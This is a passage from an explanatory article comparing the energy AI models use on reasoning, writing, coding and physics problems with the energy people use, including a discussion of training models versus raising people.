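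A hypothetical service shows how the two trends combine. Suppose that better chips and software cut its energy per token to a quarter, and that it then starts to reason before answering:

| | Output tokens | Energy per token | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, before | 500 | 2 J | 0.28 Wh |
| Direct answer, after | 500 | 0.5 J | 0.07 Wh |
| Reasoning answer, after | 10,000 | 0.75 J | 2.1 Wh |

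The reasoning answer uses more energy per token than the new direct answer because the model has to read back more text for later tokens. Each token still uses less than half as much energy as before the improvements, but the whole answer uses more than seven times as much.

Longer reasoning can be worth the extra energy if it solves more problems, but only up to a point. In the SIMPLE paper, accuracy per joule was highest at an intermediate reasoning budget and up to three times lower at the shortest and longest budgets.

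Hausfather's log shows the same two trends. He estimates that his eight weeks of work would have used 950 kWh on 2020 hardware, instead of 170 kWh. The same number of ordinary chat prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

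## How does the energy compare with a person's?

On competition mathematics, a strong student's brain uses about 5 Wh per correct answer, and the GPUs running a strong open-weight model use between 1.5 and 50 Wh, so neither has a clear advantage by this measure. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the person's energy use is counted. A person's power use ranges from about 1 watt for the extra effort of thinking hard to about 10,000 watts for an American's share of the country's total energy use. Including the rest of the data centre only doubles or triples the GPU figure.

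### Four ways to count a person

The narrowest count includes only the extra energy the brain uses to think hard. A common estimate is about 5% more than at rest, or about 1 watt.

The comparable figure for a model is the energy that one more request adds to a GPU that is already running. Ma and colleagues' measurements of Gemma 4 31B allow a rough estimate. Their H100 used 12.7 joules to produce one token for a single request, and about 33 joules in total to produce one token for each of 64 requests. The other 63 requests therefore added about 0.33 joules each, nearly two thirds of the average of 0.52 joules per request. An extra task makes much more difference to a GPU's energy use than to a brain's.

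A broader count includes all the power the brain uses. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of biological and artificial computing, gives a figure of about 20 watts. It's fair to compare this with the figure for the GPUs alone, because both cover the part that does the computing and leave out whatever keeps it running.

The whole human body uses about 100 watts. Its counterpart is the server plus the building, because a brain needs a heart and lungs much as a GPU needs a host processor and cooling. Google's figure per prompt also includes the energy used by idle machines, so a comparable figure for people could include the energy they use at rest. Someone who works 8 hours a day would then use 300 Wh per working hour.

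The widest count covers a person's share of all the energy a society uses. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, put this at 88,200 kWh a year for the average American, or about 10,000 watts around the clock, including the fuel used to produce food, heat offices and move people around. They put home electricity at 4,437 kWh a year, or about 500 watts. A computer adds relatively little. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, assume 75 watts for a laptop and 200 for a desktop.

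A comparable figure for a machine would have to include chip manufacture, training, and the developer's staff and offices. No developer has published such a total. The figures also measure different forms of energy, because the 10,000 watts are mostly fuel and data-centre figures are electricity. A fuel-burning power station uses two or three units of fuel energy to generate one unit of electricity.

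| What counts as the person's energy | Power | Closest machine boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra energy of hard thinking | 1 W | What one more request adds to a running GPU |
| Brain | 20 W | GPUs alone |
| Whole body | 100 W | Server and building, with or without idle machines |
| American's home electricity | 500 W | No close match |
| American's share of all energy | 10,000 W | Data centre, manufacture, training, staff and offices |

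### One AIME paper

AIME gives students three hours to solve 15 problems. A student who solves 12 has a score of 80%, the same as the cut-off for the strong models in the measurements by Yang and Armour. The student's brain uses

$$\frac{20\ \text{W} \times 3\ \text{h}}{12\ \text{correct answers}} = 5\ \text{Wh per correct answer}$$

This includes the time spent on the three problems the student got wrong, just as the models' figures include their failed attempts.

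The second row below multiplies the models' GPU figures by 1.7 at the low end and 2.7 at the high end to include the energy used by the rest of the data centre.

| Boundary | Student | Strong open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, or GPUs alone | 5 Wh | 1.5–50 Wh |
| Whole body, or the data centre | 25 Wh | 2.6–135 Wh |

The student's figure is within the models' range in both rows. The most efficient strong model, gpt-oss-120b, used less than a third as much energy per correct answer as the brain. GLM-4.7, at the other end of the range, used ten times as much.

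The comparison consistently favours the person or the models only when the energy boundary is drawn at an extreme. Hard thinking adds about 3 Wh to the student's energy use over the three hours, or 0.25 Wh per correct answer. Even if an extra request uses only two thirds of the average GPU energy per request, the best of the strong models would still use about 1 Wh. At the other extreme, the student's share of American home electricity is about 127 Wh per correct answer, more than almost any of the models would use, even counting the whole data centre.

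Twelve is an exceptional score, though. A student who solves five problems in the same three hours uses 12 Wh of brain energy per correct answer, and a former champion who solves 12 in one hour uses 1.7 Wh.

The models' figures also assume a fully loaded machine. If handling one request at a time raised gpt-oss-120b's energy use by the average factor of 6.6, its figure would rise from 1.5 to about 10 Wh, twice the brain's. A brain works on one problem at a time. Olin-Ammentorp considers this one of its main remaining advantages over AI hardware, which must process requests in batches to be efficient.

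### Energy per spoken word

Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy that people and language models use per word. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. For the models, he took measured GPU energy per token from the ML.ENERGY benchmark and assumed two tokens per word. The 12 models used clearly less energy per word than a person.

He counts all of the brain's energy use as energy for speech, although the brain also controls breathing and processes what the speaker sees. He argues that these functions belong in the total because they aren't optional.

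A word is a poor unit for reasoning, however, because the energy per word depends mostly on how much work the person or model does before writing the answer. Chung and colleagues measured about 2,200 joules per response for a reasoning model. If the visible part of the response were 100 words long, that would be 22 joules per word. A person who thinks for an hour and then writes 100 words uses 720 joules of brain energy per word.

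Olin-Ammentorp also makes a comparison that doesn't involve language. From the brain's power, its number of synapses and how often its neurons fire, he estimates that it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he cites fall below the lower figure, though some that use low-precision numbers reach it. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its rated speed and power, and far fewer in real use. But a synapse does more than multiply two numbers, as he acknowledges, so this comparison is of little use for estimating how much energy it takes to solve a problem.

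### Writing a page

The best-known comparisons between people and AI concern writing, and they strongly favour AI. Tomlinson and colleagues compared the carbon emissions from writing a 250-word page with those from an AI query. For the human writer, they counted a share of an American's annual emissions, about 15 tonnes, in proportion to the time the page takes. At 300 words an hour, reportedly Mark Twain's pace, that share is 1,400 grams. They estimated 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query and 1.6 grams for a BLOOM query.

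Most of the ChatGPT figure comes from training. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI fully retrained the model every month and spread the emissions over 300 million queries, which gave 1.84 grams per query. They conclude that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person, depending on the model and on whether the writer lives in India or the United States. Their ratios are somewhat higher than the per-query figures give (1,400 divided by 2.2 is about 640), but the general result is the same. The writer's laptop alone emits 27 grams, 12 times as much as the ChatGPT query.

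For illustrations, they report a 310- to 2,900-fold difference, but this estimate is weaker. They derived the illustrator's time from an average price of $200 and an hourly rate of $62.50. They assumed that the image generator DALL-E 2 emitted as much per query as ChatGPT, and they based Midjourney's figure on a rough remark by its chief executive about the number of operations per image.

Ren and colleagues did a similar calculation that includes energy. They assumed a person takes 1 hour and 40 minutes to write a 500-word page, and estimated that Llama 3 70B would use 19.5 Wh to write the same length. They mainly compare this with the writer's share of home electricity over that time. The figures below use the same method for the brain, at 20 watts, and the body, at 100 watts.

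| Human energy counted | Energy per page | Multiple of Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 33 Wh | 1.7 |
| Indian home electricity | 66 Wh | 3.4 |
| Whole body | 167 Wh | 8.5 |
| American home electricity | 850 Wh | 44 |
| American's share of all energy | 16,800 Wh | 860 |

The person's energy varies 500-fold, although the page and the writing time are the same in every row. An American's page takes 13 times as much home electricity as an Indian's. Most of that difference is unrelated to writing, so Llama's 44-fold advantage largely reflects how Americans live.

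The model's energy figure is also badly out of date. It implies 54 joules of GPU energy per token, well above the 33 joules Yang and Armour measured for a model of this size handling only one request at a time. Oviedo and colleagues' simulation of a newer Llama model of the same size implies about 0.2 Wh for a page, a hundredth of the figure Ren and colleagues used. With that value, the writer's brain alone would use about 160 times as much energy as the model.

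This makes the case for AI much stronger for ordinary prose, provided the page is good enough, which neither study tested. Tomlinson and colleagues assume adequate quality and leave out revision because people revise both AI and human text. Ren and colleagues don't compare quality either.

The result for writing doesn't apply to reasoning tasks. A model writes a page in a few hundred tokens, while a person needs more than an hour. But on AIME, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens for a problem that takes a good student 12 minutes.

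### Programs that run for years

The energy used to write a program may be only a small part of the total, because the program uses electricity every time it runs. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) found that human reference solutions were, on average, about 1.17 times as energy-efficient to run as model-written programs for the same problems. Of the models in the study, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally wrote the most efficient code, and Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the least efficient.

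All of these models are old now, and a reference solution is probably better than what a hurried programmer would write. But the result shows that a small difference in code quality can quickly outweigh the energy used to write the code. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours for a job, during which their whole body uses 800 Wh, and a coding agent uses 150 Wh, Bahi's rough reference value. The agent saves 650 Wh. If its program then uses 17% more energy to run than the programmer's would, the extra energy cancels the saving by the time the programmer's version would have used 3.8 kWh. On a server drawing 100 watts, that takes 38 hours.

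Agents also tend to work alongside programmers instead of replacing them. Hausfather estimated that he used 170 kWh in eight weeks with a coding agent, which averages 126 watts around the clock, slightly more than his own body used. If he worked 40 hours a week, the agent averaged about 530 watts during working hours.

### Checking the answer

A person also uses energy to write the prompt and check the result. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute writing a query and a few seconds waiting for the answer accounts for 30 grams of emissions, about 15 times as much as the AI system.

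Using a model reduces total energy, on any given way of counting the person, only if

$$E_{\text{model}} < P \times (t_{\text{alone}} - t_{\text{with model}})$$

where $E_{\text{model}}$ is the model's energy, $P$ is the person's power use and the two times are how long the person works without and with the model. With Bahi's reference values, the person has to save at least this much time:

| Human energy counted | One reasoning answer (4.7 Wh) | One coding-agent job (150 Wh) |
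|---|---|---|
| Brain | 14 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Whole body | 3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| American home electricity | 33 seconds | 18 minutes |

A wrong answer saves no time. If a coding agent fails twice before it succeeds, the user has to save three times as much time to break even on energy, plus the time spent spotting the failures. Checking can take nearly as long as doing the work, for instance when a proof is long and unfamiliar.

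### People go on living

A writer who hands a page to a chatbot still uses energy to stay alive and to run household appliances such as a fridge, yet all these calculations count that energy as something a model could save. The model could save only the extra energy of hard thinking, and it may not save even that, since the writer will probably think about something else.

Ren and colleagues defend the wider count by comparing it with wages, which pay for a share of someone's life, including commuting and basic needs. They argue that environmental accounting should work the same way. The wider count makes sense for comparing how much energy two ways of working need per page over the long run, but it doesn't predict how electricity use will change when people adopt the models. Ren and colleagues expect a mix of human and AI work instead of simple replacement, and warn that the savings may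 lead people to produce more.

Bahi's rule for the added demand is that a billion people each using 24 Wh a day create an average load of one gigawatt. One coding-agent job per person per day, at 150 Wh each, would therefore add about 6 gigawatts to the roughly 100 gigawatts that those people's bodies already use.

### A day's work in theoretical physics

Most published comparisons cover routine writing by models now several generations old. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much harder test. It does not report energy use but gives enough detail to estimate it. Experts contributed 50 unpublished, well-defined calculations from current research. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while physicists from neighbouring fields would need considerably longer.

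Each of five agents attempted every problem once, with access to the web and a small virtual machine for running scripts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems. The prices below are what the providers would charge for the tokens, and the last column shows the most electricity each price could buy at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Agent's model | Solved | Tokens per problem | Price per solved problem | Price limit |
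|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.75 million | $2.37 | 24 kWh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4.2 million | $5.23 | 52 kWh |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 12 million | $2.79 | 28 kWh |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 21 million | $1.39 | 14 kWh |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 19 million | $14.84 | 148 kWh |

DeepSeek was the cheapest per solved problem but failed on almost half of the problems. Astra used by far the fewest tokens, but it may not have used the least energy.

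Over eight hours of work, a physicist's brain uses 0.16 kWh and the whole body 0.8 kWh. The physicist's share of American home electricity is about 4 kWh. All of these are far below the upper limit of 24 kWh based on Astra's price, so the price doesn't show whether Astra uses more or less energy than the physicist. Rounding Astra's average price up to $3 raises the limit to 30 kWh, nearly 190 times the brain's energy. The limit is lower than the physicist's figure only on the widest count, an American's share of all energy use, which is about 80 kWh over eight hours. If each unit of electricity takes three units of fuel, Astra's limit rises from 24 kWh to 72, only slightly below that figure.

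The token counts allow a closer guess. Per problem, Astra processed about 59,000 tokens of new input and 671,000 of cached text, and wrote 18,000. With Couch's energy factors for coding agents, this works out as follows:

| Tokens | Assumed Wh per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 390 | 23 Wh |
| Cached text | 39 | 26 Wh |
| Output | 1,950 | 36 Wh |
| Total | | 85 Wh |

Couch derived his factors from an estimate for a much older model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows Astra's size. If his factors are up to three times too high or too low, the total could be from about 30 to 250 Wh. That range includes the brain's 160 Wh but is well below the whole body's 800 Wh. The whole body is the fairer comparison because Couch's factors cover the server and the building. Astra probably used less energy on these problems than an expert who needed a full day. The estimate is too rough to give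 a precise ratio, and an expert who finished in an hour would use only 100 Wh for the whole body, which is within Astra's estimated range.

The human time is also uncertain. One contributor took about a day to adapt the calculation for a black-hole problem, but had co-authored the paper the problem builds on. Chandra and colleagues think other qualified experts would have needed several days before modern agents existed. Some contributors also used AI tools for their own solutions, so not all of the human work was unaided.

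Unlike in most such comparisons, the difference in quality here doesn't count against the model. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of those cases. A fair comparison would have to include the experts' mistakes and the time they spent correcting them.

However, the problems all had known methods and checkable answers. The comparison leaves out choosing a worthwhile problem and turning it into a calculation, which take up much of a physicist's time.

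Failures matter far more on open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attempted 68 unresolved conjectures, with a limit of $300 on each attempt. It resolved two, and the other 66 attempts reached the limit without a verified solution. The failed attempts therefore cost about $9,900 per resolved conjecture. If Astra used as much energy per dollar as in the physics estimate, they used roughly 360 kWh per resolved conjecture, as much as a person's brain uses in two years or their whole body in five months. Mathematicians have also spent time on such conjectures without resolving them, but nobody has recorded how much.

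### Training a model and raising a person

A person has to grow up and learn before solving any physics problem. Sam Altman raised this point on 20 February 2026, at an event in New Delhi hosted by The Indian Express, when someone asked him about the energy used to train large models. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his reply: "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He mentioned 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. In a longer quotation from Gizmodo, he also included the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived.

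Altman objected to people comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses for one "inference query" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). Tom's Hardware reported that he called this comparison "unfair". He was right on this point, because a fair comparison either includes both the model's training and the person's upbringing or leaves out both.

The reaction was mostly hostile. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) describes criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates, and Gizmodo reports a cold reception on social media. There are good reasons to object to the comparison. Developers train models to provide a service and could decide not to, whereas parents don't raise children to get answers to questions, and those children would eat just as much if nobody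 had built a language model.

At 100 watts, a human body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. The frontier model in Bashir and colleagues' example took 45,000 megawatt-hours to train, about as much as 2,600 people's bodies use in that time. If we count home electricity instead of food energy, training took about as much as 500 Americans use in their first twenty years.

Olin-Ammentorp gives a smaller ratio, equating the energy of 25 years of human life with that of training one 10-billion-parameter model. But training energy doesn't depend only on a model's size. Morrison and colleagues' figures imply that training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model took about 725 megawatt-hours. That is 33 times the energy of those 25 years, though the model has only about three times as many parameters as Olin-Ammentorp's.

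Spreading these totals over their uses reverses the result. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 working hours, so each hour carries about 220 Wh of upbringing, more than twice what the body uses in that hour. In Bashir and colleagues' example, each request's share of training is only 0.036 Wh for a heavily used model, or 9 Wh for one that gets 10 million requests a day. Suppose that a physics problem takes an agent 50 requests:

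| | Energy to solve the problem | Share of training or upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist, eight hours, whole body | 800 Wh | 1,750 Wh |
| Heavily used model | 85 Wh | 2 Wh |
| Lightly used model | 85 Wh | 450 Wh |

Including training and upbringing therefore favours the model in this example, even if few people use it. The model in the last row would lose its advantage over the physicist if it served fewer than about 2 million requests a day. The calculation also assigns all the energy of a person's upbringing to paid work, which overstates work's share because people also raise families and have friends. Spreading that energy over all of a person's waking hours would reduce the physicist's share to less than a third.

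Developers also replace their models quickly. If each model is in service for 500 days, as in the example, a developer would train 29 models over the span of a 40-year career. A person keeps learning on the job, and Olin-Ammentorp points out that the brain doesn't need a separate training phase to do so. The shares in the table already account for replacement, because they spread the energy of each training run over only 500 days.

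The appeal to evolution is the weakest part of Altman's argument. If a physicist's energy total has to include the energy used by all earlier generations, the model's total has to include it too, because developers train models on text that people wrote. This is like adding a teacher model's training energy to a distilled student's total, except that the teachers here are people, who had already written most of the text for other reasons.
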